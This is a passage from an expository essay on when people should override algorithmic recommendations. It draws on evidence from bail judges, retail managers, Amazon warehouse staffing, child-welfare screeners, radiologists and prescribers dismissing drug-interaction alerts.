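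These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Green was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but his main objection also applies to the final text. Someone can know about automation bias and still be subject to it, and Article 14 does not itself require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors.

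In the United States, software that gives clinicians recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One is that its makers must intend it to let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration applies this test. Software that analyses medical images fails another of the conditions, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

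People can better judge whether advice is relevant when they can see its basis. A doctor who sees that a recommendation rests on a blood test from before a transfusion can tell that it may no longer fit the patient. But the test is about whether clinicians could review the basis, and they may seldom do so in a hospital that gives them two minutes per patient.

California took a more direct approach in September 2026, when it banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Green's warning about the word "solely" applies to this ban. If an employer could comply by having a supervisor approve each dismissal without reading it, workers would gain very little. Their protection depends on whether the supervisor has to look into the facts herself.

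### Who takes the blame

Rules about who decides also affect who gets the blame, and this can change the decisions. The best evidence is *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a working paper that studied about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases from before and after a June 2011 state law. Judges could already learn whether a points system rated a defendant's risk of rearrest or missing court as low, moderate or high. The law kept these ratings but added a recommendation that judges not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

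Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, meaning release without posting money. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because the ratings themselves influenced judges and the two groups' criminal records differed, so the recommendation accounts for up to 6.2 points. Judges had apparently not consulted the ratings in about a fifth of cases before the law, and allowing for this gives a range of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since only 16% of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, the recommendation raised lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30–40%.

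New information about risk does not explain the change. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, and judges had little need for a rating to see that these people were low risk.

Albright's explanation is liability. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can check whether a person kept in jail would have behaved well. McKay (2025) quotes Albright in *Who decides?* as saying that, with the law in place, the legislature may take some of the blame for a lenient choice.

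In Albright's model, a judge compares her own expected losses from the two choices. Suppose that requiring money bail leads to detention half the time, that detaining someone is a loss of 1 to her, and that a crime by someone she released brings criticism she counts as a loss of 4. Money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5, so she requires it if the chance of misconduct is above 0.5/4 = 12.5%. If the recommendation reduces the loss from criticism to 2.5, the threshold rises to 20%. She then no longer requires money bail from a defendant with a 15% risk, although her estimate of the risk has not changed.

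The court data do not record blame, so this is an interpretation. Judges may also have respected the legislature's wishes or preferred not to give a reason for an override. But elections, when judges have more reason to fear blame, offer some support for this interpretation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to normal, and misconduct before trial changed little.

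Whoever writes the recommendation therefore has a lot of influence, even if judges are free to ignore it. Kentucky recommended leniency for anyone with fewer than 14 points. Albright calculates that a cut-off of four points would have matched how often judges were already lenient. Either cut-off could be used with the same risk scores, so choosing one is a decision about aims. Kentucky's legislature made that decision openly.

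If officials follow advice because they fear blame, designers can change when the system gives it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* suggests giving recommendations less often if people are afraid to depart from them, and giving none when the machine is least certain. This withholds some information but leaves officials free to use what only they know.

Kentucky's judges could pass some of the blame to the legislature, but people who work with automated systems often take the blame themselves. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over what happened can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

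Green describes a case of this in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed its users. The detectives could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detectives.

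An agreement made in advance can assign blame according to who had control. If the owner tells the manager to follow the program on ordinary Saturdays, he should answer for a bad forecast himself or take it up with the supplier. He can fairly blame her for failing to report the street closure if he gave her a way to report it and the authority to act on it.

There is a good argument for naming a person who answers for every decision. A worker who loses her job can reasonably demand the reasons and a chance to show that they rest on a mistake. A program can print reasons, but nobody can hold it to them or make it put things right. Some people conclude that a human being must also make or check each decision, but that does not follow, since company directors answer for many decisions they never saw. The named person does need to know the reasons and have the power to reverse the decision, because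 otherwise she can only apologise and take the blame for the organisation.

Green doubts that a right to human review gives people much protection, because they have to ask for it after the harm has happened, and many do not know how. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 150 wrong. If a fifth of the people it wronged appeal and the reviewer recognises two-thirds of those mistakes, she will correct 20 and 130 will remain. If most of the 20 involve the same fault, the agency can still look for it in the other decisions without waiting for more people to complain.

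## What happens when managers override schedules and stock orders

The four answers differ partly on a factual question, whether the people who receive machine advice have useful information that the machine lacks. Retail is a good place to look for evidence because chains use software to order stock and plan shifts, managers can often change its recommendations, and sales figures arrive within weeks.

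To find out whether an override helped, a company needs to know what would have happened without it, but it normally sees only the results of what it did. If a buyer keeps a product that the software recommended dropping, the company learns how well that product sold, but not what another product would have earned on the same shelf.

### A trial that ignored some of the buyers' overrides

In 2020 Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported a field experiment that solved this problem at an American car parts retailer. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the retailer had built an algorithm to identify products that sold too poorly to justify keeping them on the shelf. It forecast demand for each item in each store from data such as local car registrations, the weather and the product's history. The buyers who chose the stock rejected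 more than half of its recommendations and kept the products.

Stocking too many or too few parts is expensive in the car parts trade. Each car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and the industry's stock turns over only about once a year, so an unwanted part can sit on a shelf for a long time. But people need their cars, so a customer who can't get a part today will buy it somewhere else.

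Kesavan and Kushwaha had the retailer follow the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignore them in a random selection of others. The random selection allowed them to compare profits with and without the overrides. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

The stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. For products new to the market, however, the overrides made stores over 23% more profitable. The algorithm did better only on mature and declining products, but these made up the vast majority of the stock.

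The researchers' explanation is that a new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers see the early demand for a part before retailers do. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers discuss this demand all the time. For an older part, the sales history probably already contains most of what a supplier could tell a buyer.

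A company could use this result by accepting buyers' overrides for new products and following the algorithm for the rest. Suppose new products bring in 10% of its profit. A 23% gain on them adds 2.3% to total profit, so the overrides of older products must have reduced it by about 8.1% to produce an overall loss of 5.77%. Under the new rule, profit would be 2.3% higher than with the algorithm alone. The company could apply this rule in advance because it knows how long each product has been on the market.

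The result for new products comes from one retailer in an unusual trade, so other companies should run their own trials before copying the rule. The trial also measured the buyers' performance by one year's profit. A buyer who keeps slow-selling parts so that customers learn to try her stores first could do worse on that measure even if her decision increases profit over five years.

### Orders that managers move to quieter days

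Other overrides correct for something the software leaves out every week. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied a supermarket chain whose system advised managers on what to order. They used data on orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations from five stores. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones.

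A manager might override a stock order to avoid overtime. Suppose the system orders 200 cases for Wednesday and 600 for Friday, and the staff can shelve 400 a day in normal hours. If the manager moves 200 cases from Friday to Wednesday, the shop stores them for two extra days but avoids overtime on Friday. A system that counts only the cost of holding stock will classify the change as a mistake.

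The changes varied with factors such as shelf space, uncertainty about demand and the size of a case compared with average sales. From this, van Donselaar and colleagues inferred that managers were improving on the system by considering the cost of handling goods in the shop and the chance of extra sales when shelves were better stocked, both of which the system left out.

Managers can also change orders because their incentives differ from the system's objective of minimising costs. If head office criticises a manager for empty shelves but never for excess stock, she has a reason to order early even when doing so costs the chain money.

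Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted the system's orders automatically. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, and goods stayed in stock for about as long. This resembles Goldberg's finding that formulas fitted to clinicians' diagnoses did better than the clinicians. The managers had noticed a real fault in the advice, but they didn't have to keep correcting it by hand.

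A field experiment on automatic ordering, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), reflects less well on managers. Store managers constantly postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. The researchers attribute this to behavioural biases. Managers changed the timing of orders in both studies, so a company cannot tell from the changes alone whether its managers know something useful. Software that learned from biased changes would repeat the bias in every order.

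### Which changes to a forecast help

Forecasts are easier to check than orders, because a company can compare both the software's forecast and the manager's with actual demand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust the software's forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies.

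Large adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Planners probably need a definite reason, such as a promotion, to change a forecast a lot, but may make a small change just because the number looks slightly wrong. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went the wrong way, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

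We can work out how good an adjustment has to be. Let *e* be the correction that the software's forecast needed, meaning the actual figure minus the forecast, and let *d* be the adjustment the person made. The squared error falls by

*e*² − (*e* − *d*)² = *d*(2*e* − *d*).

If the forecast was 300 and 340 customers came, the error *e* is 40. Raising the forecast by 60 overshoots but still helps, because the error falls from 40 to 20. Raising it by 100 makes the forecast worse, because the error grows to 60. An adjustment in the right direction helps as long as it is less than twice the correction needed.

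For a set of adjustments, *β* is the average of *ed* divided by the average of *d*². It is the slope of a line through the origin that predicts the correction needed from the adjustment made. The adjustments reduce the average squared error if *β* is above one-half. The company can reduce it further by multiplying every adjustment by *β*, as long as its managers keep adjusting in the same way.

Suppose a chain's records give a *β* of 0.3 for upward adjustments and 0.8 for downward ones. Applying the upward adjustments in full makes the forecasts worse, but they still contain some information. When a manager wants to add 50 customers to a forecast, the chain should add 15, and when she wants to take off 50, it should take off 40. This keeps what the managers know and reduces the effect of their optimism.

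### Schedules that affect how people work

A staff schedule is harder to check than a forecast because it changes the behaviour of the people who work it. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) examines how shop managers can raise productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour. This does not mean that overrides usually raise productivity. The work also forms a chapter of Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024).

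A manager may see the problems caused by changing people's hours. Many retailers use software that frequently alters schedules to match expected demand, so that they don't pay staff to stand idle. In another chapter, written with Ananth Raman, Kwon argues that inconsistent schedules may help managers match staff to demand but can make lateness and absence more common. A program that counts everyone on the roster as present will not account for this.

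The clothing company Gap tested more stable schedules in a randomised experiment over nine months in 2015 and 2016. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports that 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago took part, of which 19 tried to introduce five changes:

- fixed start and end times for shifts;
- a core schedule that gave workers the same shifts each week;
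- at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-time staff;
- extra staffing budgets for times when the researchers' analysis showed that a store had too few people;
- an app through which workers could change their shifts and managers could post or remove them.

Sales rose by 3.3% and labour costs fell by 1.8% in these 19 stores relative to the others, so productivity rose by 5.1%. Workers put in more effort, turned more visitors into customers and sold more expensive goods. The labour savings came from fewer late arrivals rather than fewer scheduled hours. When workers arrived on time, their colleagues didn't have to skip breaks or stay on to cover for them. One manager said that a worker who came in every Tuesday knew which promotion ran that day and put up the signs without being told.

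The 5.1% gain comes from comparing all 19 stores with the rest. Each of the 19 could choose which changes to make, and some did little. After adjusting for how far stores adopted the changes, the researchers estimated a gain of 16.4%. A simple version of this adjustment divides the overall gain by the share of the programme that stores carried out, so a share of 31% would turn 5.1% into about 16.4%. The larger figure depends on stronger assumptions, such as that the experiment could have raised productivity only through the changes stores adopted. The 5.1% figure is the safer guide to what a company would gain by asking its managers to try the changes.

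The experiment did not compare managers with a scheduling program, and it cannot separate the effect of stable shifts from that of the extra staff and the app. But it shows that a company can lose money by matching staff to demand too closely. When the manager in the earlier shop example overrides a roster to keep shifts stable, she may also be serving the owner's interest in profit.

If stable shifts matter only because they raise sales, designers could add that effect to the scheduling program. Workers also value stable shifts because they can arrange childcare and know when to catch the bus. A company might think it should offer stable shifts for that reason even if they brought in no extra money.

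### The dispute over Amazon's staffing software

Amazon's warehouse managers and the company disagreed in 2026 about software that moves workers around warehouses during a shift. Business Insider made the dispute public in a report based on internal documents and Slack messages. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) describes one of the tools, Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing every few minutes and recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. The internal documents projected savings of nearly seven million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon says these figures are theoretical because it is still testing the system.

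Some managers overrode the software or asked engineers to switch it off. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, adds that some warehouses assigned too many people to an area or altered time records to hide hours, according to the documents. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, a manager asked for an immediate stop and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to pause it.

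The managers said the software lacked context they had on the warehouse floor. These are some of their complaints, with records that could help test each one.

| Managers' complaint | Records that could test it |
|---|---|
| The software reacts to brief lulls by recommending fewer staff | Package volumes in the minutes after each recommendation |
| It takes workers away from urgent areas | Late packages in those areas, with and without the move |
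| It makes packages circulate instead of going through the first time | The number of times each package goes round, with and without the software |
| It ignores differences between workers | Each worker's past output at the task |

Some of these complaints are plausible. If walking to another area takes five minutes each way, a worker who moves because of a ten-minute lull will do no useful work before she has to return. But some managers also wanted to keep more staff in their own areas to maintain productivity there, even though another area may have needed them more.

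Local knowledge can also include prejudice. One manager asked whether the system understood that a tall, heavy man was better at chasing packages than a small 67-year-old woman. He may have been right about these two people, but their past output would be a fairer and more accurate guide than their age and size.

Amazon drew a different lesson from the overrides, concluding in its documents that recommendations alone would not change managers' behaviour. It wrote in one planning document, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." The company planned to limit how far managers could depart from the software, and to use a fall in manual interventions as a measure of success.

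According to IT之家, Amazon told Business Insider that the report's premise was wrong. The company said it was testing the tools at a few US sites to give managers better information, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. It also said that the messages came from a few managers in a channel meant for feedback, and that the quotations from an early planning document did not describe the current system. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* says it is not yet clear whether the system will work better with fewer human decisions.

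We can't tell from the published complaints or plans who was right. Managers are more likely to write to engineers about bad recommendations than about good ones, so we couldn't work out how often the software fails even from a long list of failures. An override shows only that a manager disagreed with the software, so we can't use the number of overrides to estimate how often managers were mistaken.

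One of Amazon's documents argued that the company could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its advice. This is partly right, because if managers never move the workers, Amazon cannot see what the moves would have achieved. But it can still check the software's forecasts of package volume, since the packages arrive whether or not anyone follows the staffing advice. If Amazon enforced the advice everywhere, it would have no overrides to study and could not learn whether they help. Enforcing it in a random selection of warehouses would let the company compare warehouses where managers can override the advice with warehouses where they can't.

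Hidden hours make the software's measurement of productivity worse. Suppose 12 people handle 1,200 packages an hour, but the manager has recorded only ten of them. The software will calculate that each person handles 120 packages an hour instead of 100. If it then assigns ten people to the next 1,200 packages, they will handle only 1,000 in an hour. The manager will conclude, with some reason, that the software always assigns too few people. An open override would have protected her area just as well while keeping the data accurate.

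### Asking people for the missing fact

A company can ask people what the software is missing instead of letting them replace its answer. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Rouba Ibrahim, Song-Hee Kim and Jordan Tong, 2021) studies this approach. One use is predicting how long a surgery will take, since the surgeon may know something about the patient that isn't in the data.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong recommend that a hospital ask the surgeon how much the algorithm should change its prediction because of information it did not use, instead of asking for her own prediction and feeding that to the algorithm. The two questions would be equally useful if people were perfectly consistent. But people make random errors when they combine the facts that the algorithm already has, and asking for an adjustment doesn't require them to combine those facts.

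Suppose an algorithm uses a patient's records to predict that an operation will take 120 minutes, and the surgeon knows of a complication that will add 30. If she estimates the whole duration herself, she is typically off by 20 minutes in weighing the records and by 10 in judging the complication. If these errors are unrelated, her prediction is typically off by √(20² + 10²), or about 22 minutes. If she estimates only the effect of the complication and adds it to the algorithm's prediction, she is typically off by 10 minutes, provided the algorithm's prediction from the records is correct. The advantage shrinks if most of her error comes from judging the complication.

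Ibrahim, Kim and Tong found support for this reasoning in controlled experiments with students and online workers. The reasoning also fits Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's finding that participants made better predictions when they adjusted an algorithm's answer only for their private information.

A person who cannot judge the effect of a fact can report it and leave the estimate to the software. A patent application, *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), describes a method of this kind for planning demand:

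1. The software makes a forecast.
2. The user reports an event that she knows about from private information.
3. The software estimates the effect of the event.
4. It uses that estimate and earlier demand to adjust the forecast.

If street closures had cut attendance by 70% to 90% on five past Saturdays, an average of 80%, the software could reduce a forecast of 300 to 60. If nobody had recorded a closure before, the software would have little data for estimating the effect, and the manager's own estimate might be the best available.

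Researchers in several settings favour this division of work. *Using automation as a tool in forecasting*, from the University of Arkansas, describes Human-Guided Learning, a technique that Rebekah Brau, John Aloysius and Enno Siemsen developed and tested to combine planners' judgement with a forecasting model. After the car-parts trial, George Mason University suggested that buyers might choose which products to stock and the algorithm then divide them among the stores. The buyers would still use what they had heard from suppliers but would make far fewer decisions.

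However, people need a way to report the fact in time. A shop manager has days to report a closure, but a warehouse manager cannot fill in a form every few minutes. A button that marks an area as urgent for the next half-hour might be enough for the warehouse. But managers might press it too often to keep their staff, so the company would need to check whether the areas they marked were busier.

### What would show whether overrides are worth keeping

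A company needs to record each override, the reason for it, and what people actually did. A store may receive an order for 40 cases but have room to shelve only 30, or someone may be ill, leaving four people on a roster of five.

These records may be enough to judge forecasts. The company can calculate *β* for different kinds of adjustment and see which ones improve accuracy. But sometimes the company's decision limits the outcome. If a manager forecasts 30 sales and orders 30 units of a product that 50 customers want, the shop will sell 30 and her forecast will look perfect. The company needs to count days when it ran out of stock, or use only outcomes that its decision could not have changed.

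Companies need to test overrides of orders and schedules with a comparison like Kesavan and Kushwaha's, in which the company chooses at random which overrides to honour. They should exempt overrides made for safety, such as one that keeps a goods lift attended. When one decision affects the next, they should randomise whole stores instead of individual overrides. For example, ignoring one change to a delivery alters the shop's stock the next day, and workers can't feel the benefit of a stable schedule if it changes every other week.

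The trial has to be large because daily profits vary a lot for reasons unrelated to overrides. Suppose daily profit typically varies by £200 and honouring an override adds £20 on average. With 200 honoured overrides and 200 ignored ones, the standard error of the difference is £200 × √(2/200) = £20, so the company could easily mistake a real gain for chance. With 3,200 in each group, the standard error falls to £5 and the gain would be clear. Assigning whole stores would require even more data, because days in the same store are not independent.

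The company should then look separately at groups of overrides that it can recognise in advance, such as those for new products or local events. An average over all overrides would have led the car-parts retailer to ignore its buyers completely. But if a company examines 20 groups, one may look good by luck, so it should test a promising group again on new cases.

The company also has to measure every outcome it cares about. A trial of schedules that counted only this month's wages would miss lateness, resignations and lost sales. The company should also count the time managers spend looking for reasons to override. If a manager checks each recommendation for five minutes and overrides one in ten, she spends 50 minutes checking for every override. At £24 an hour, that costs £20, which would use up the whole gain in the example.

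## What happens when judges, caseworkers and doctors override

Researchers who study decisions about people usually work from records of ordinary decisions or from experiments on old cases, because they can't fairly test overrides by ignoring some at random, as a chain of shops can with its managers' overrides. A court, for example, would have to jail people at random to find out whether its judges were right to release them.

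### The outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court records whether he misses court or the police arrest him again, but when she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. Because of this selective-outcome problem, a court can see how an override turned out only if the judge released the defendant.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 90 of the same 100 defendants. They agree on releasing 80, and each would release ten whom the other would detain. The judge's decisions are followed. Eight of the 80 commit misconduct, and so do three of the ten whom only she wanted to release, so her misconduct rate is 11 in 90, or 12%. The algorithm's rate depends on how the ten people she detained would have behaved. It would have been 9% if none of them had committed misconduct and 20% if all of them had.

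If we assume that those ten would have behaved like released defendants with similar scores, we also assume that the judge had no good reason to detain them, and whether the judge had one is what we want to find out.

Angelova and colleagues got around the problem by studying a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where the court assigns bail cases to judges more or less by chance. Each judge therefore sees similar defendants on average, but some judges release many more of them. Suppose one judge releases 90% of the defendants with low risk scores, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. Another releases 95% of a similar group, and 12.5% of them commit misconduct. If the misconduct rate keeps rising at the same pace, it would reach 13% for a judge who releases everyone. That 13% is an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom real judges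 detained.

Repeating this for different cut-off scores shows how the algorithm would have done at any release rate. Let *Y* be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct when released and 0 if not, and let *s*<sub>j</sub> be the cut-off at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as judge *j*. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

Δ<sub>j</sub> = E[*Y* | judge *j* releases] − E[*Y* | score ≤ *s*<sub>j</sub>].

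The first term comes from court records and the second from the extended line. If Δ<sub>j</sub> is positive, the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate. The judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, so the test measures her predictions separately from how much risk she considers acceptable. She does not count as mistaken merely for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

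The result depends on how the researchers extend the line. When they extended it only to the most lenient judge, and allowed for every possible outcome among the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. If they had not used the random assignment of cases, they could have said only that the share was between 0% and 98%.

### Most judges made the decisions worse

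NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

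The judges seem to have detained many of the wrong people. They released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct (a missed hearing or an arrest). The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Per 1,000 defendants, releasing everyone would have meant 170 more people free and 147 cases of misconduct instead of 132. On these figures, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released. The 9% is a rough estimate, because an error of one point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. Someone still has to decide whether freeing 170 people is worth 15 more cases of misconduct.

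Judges might have had aims other than reducing misconduct. The law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they could still care more about violence than about missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only new arrests, only violent ones, and a measure that weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and got similar results. They also found that the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to treat White and non-White defendants of equal risk more equally than the algorithm did.

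### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often. They also resembled the others in experience, gender, race and political affiliation. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this could be chance. The researchers tested eight characteristics, and even if none mattered, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level.

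Both groups also used the algorithm's data in nearly the same way. The researchers built a separate model for each group that predicted its decisions from those data alone, and the two models performed almost identically. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had, while the better judges outperformed theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used facts that the algorithm did not use.

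Most of these facts were in a report that judges read before a hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race, while the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

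Weaker judges also reacted to events that had little to do with the case before them. After they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pre-trial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, people released after such an event were no less likely to commit misconduct than those released before it, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

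The better judges' results may also have another explanation. These judges were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, whereas the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage comes from those measures rather than from predicting who was dangerous. A court would still want this advantage, but it could also get it by adding supervision to the algorithm's recommendations.

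### Screeners who saw the wrong score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how people respond to wrong machine advice when nobody has warned them. The county's child-welfare hotline has used a risk score from 1 to 20 since August 2016. The score reflects the chance that a child will be removed from home or that someone will call about the child again. For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zero for facts about a family, so the screeners who took the calls sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

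The screeners seem not to have discovered the fault, but they often recognised that a family was at higher risk than the score indicated. These figures are for families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15.

| | Displayed score too low | Displayed score correct or too high |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners sent the family for investigation | Almost 60% | About 30% |
| Agency offered services after investigating | More than half | 15% |

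If screeners had simply followed the score, the two figures in the first row would be the same. The second row suggests they were right to override it, since the social workers who visited these families also found more that needed help.

Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a label that made investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Screeners sent 66% of all families with this label for investigation, and 57% of those who had it by mistake. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that screeners corrected overestimates at all. They may have thought it safer to investigate, because if a child comes to harm after a screener dismisses a call, the mistake is visible. Albright thinks Kentucky's judges feared mistakes of this kind.

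The screeners were well placed to check the score because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed, so it is unclear whether newer staff would do as well.

But the study measures success by the tool's own corrected score, so it shows only that screeners could recover information a broken tool had lost. It doesn't show that they could improve on a tool that worked. The bail judges faced the harder task, because their algorithm had no known fault and they had to find something it had missed.

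The tool's target, removal from home, is also open to question because it depends partly on the agency's own decisions. AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020) offers some reassurance, since it found that children whom the tool identified as at risk were also considerably more likely to go to hospital because of injury, abuse or self-harm.

A later field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), randomly gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm. Child injuries fell by 29%. Hospital stays related to maltreatment also fell, especially among disadvantaged groups, and the agency investigated Black children less. Workers with access paid closer attention to other information that the algorithm highlighted, and they chose to investigate children at greater risk of harm whether the algorithm's score was high or low. The researchers estimate that the algorithm alone would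 have done worse on both safety and fairness.

This is the best evidence so far that caseworkers can add something to a working tool. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not the agency has investigated the family, so outcomes are available for both groups, although an investigation may itself prevent an injury. However, the experiment randomised access to the tool, not the right to override it. The 29% figure comes from comparing workers who had the tool with workers who did not, while the comparison with the algorithm alone depends on a calculation about hypothetical decisions.

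### Radiologists with an AI prediction and a patient's history

Experiments on old cases can avoid missing outcomes, because experts can assess every patient. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI had not used. Five chest specialists assessed every patient, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%.

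The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the history reduced their average error by 4%, a small gain of less than one percentage point on a typical error of about 22. Some of that gain may come from how the researchers measured accuracy, because the five specialists had seen the history too. Even so, the radiologists made some use of the history, which the AI did not have.

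The AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. But they made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologists were already confident that the condition was absent, and these losses cancelled out the gains.

The researchers explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. Let *H* be the odds of a condition that the radiologist would give without the AI. Let *K* be the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times as likely its prediction is for patients with the condition as for patients without it. The odds *O* that she reports after seeing the prediction are roughly

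log *O* = 0.26 log *K* + 0.88 log *H*.

If a radiologist's evidence and the AI's were independent, both weights should be 1. Radiologists gave the AI a weight of only 0.26, so it had little influence compared with their own reading. They also showed correlation neglect, taking *K* at face value even though the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. The formula gives odds of about 0.42, or a 30% chance. If the AI has detected something she missed, she should have gone up to 50%. If it has only detected what she had already seen, she should have stayed at 20%. 30% is too low in the first case and too high in the second, and no fixed weight would be right in both. She needs to know what the AI's prediction is based on,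 which she can't learn from a probability alone.

Because of these two mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues would assign most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. The exact division would depend on the AI system. They used a 2019 model that was given only the X-ray. If a newer system could also use the patient's history, radiologists would have less information that the AI lacked.

### Drug alerts that are true but irrelevant

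When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn her that the drug interacts with another one the patient takes. The warning can be accurate but irrelevant if the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or if the doctor has already arranged the blood tests that would reveal a problem. So many warnings are like this that doctors start to dismiss them routinely.

In primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, doctors and other prescribers received 24,849 drug interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011 and accepted 40% of them. The hospitals had already removed unimportant alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 of the overrides and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of serious harm. In 34, the drug combination could cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin, and in 26 it could damage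 the heart. Others could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so we can't apply the 68% to everyone. These figures also don't show how many patients were harmed. They are old, but the problem has lasted. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) undertook a systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, because many studies had found that clinicians often override such alerts and that the rate had been rising.

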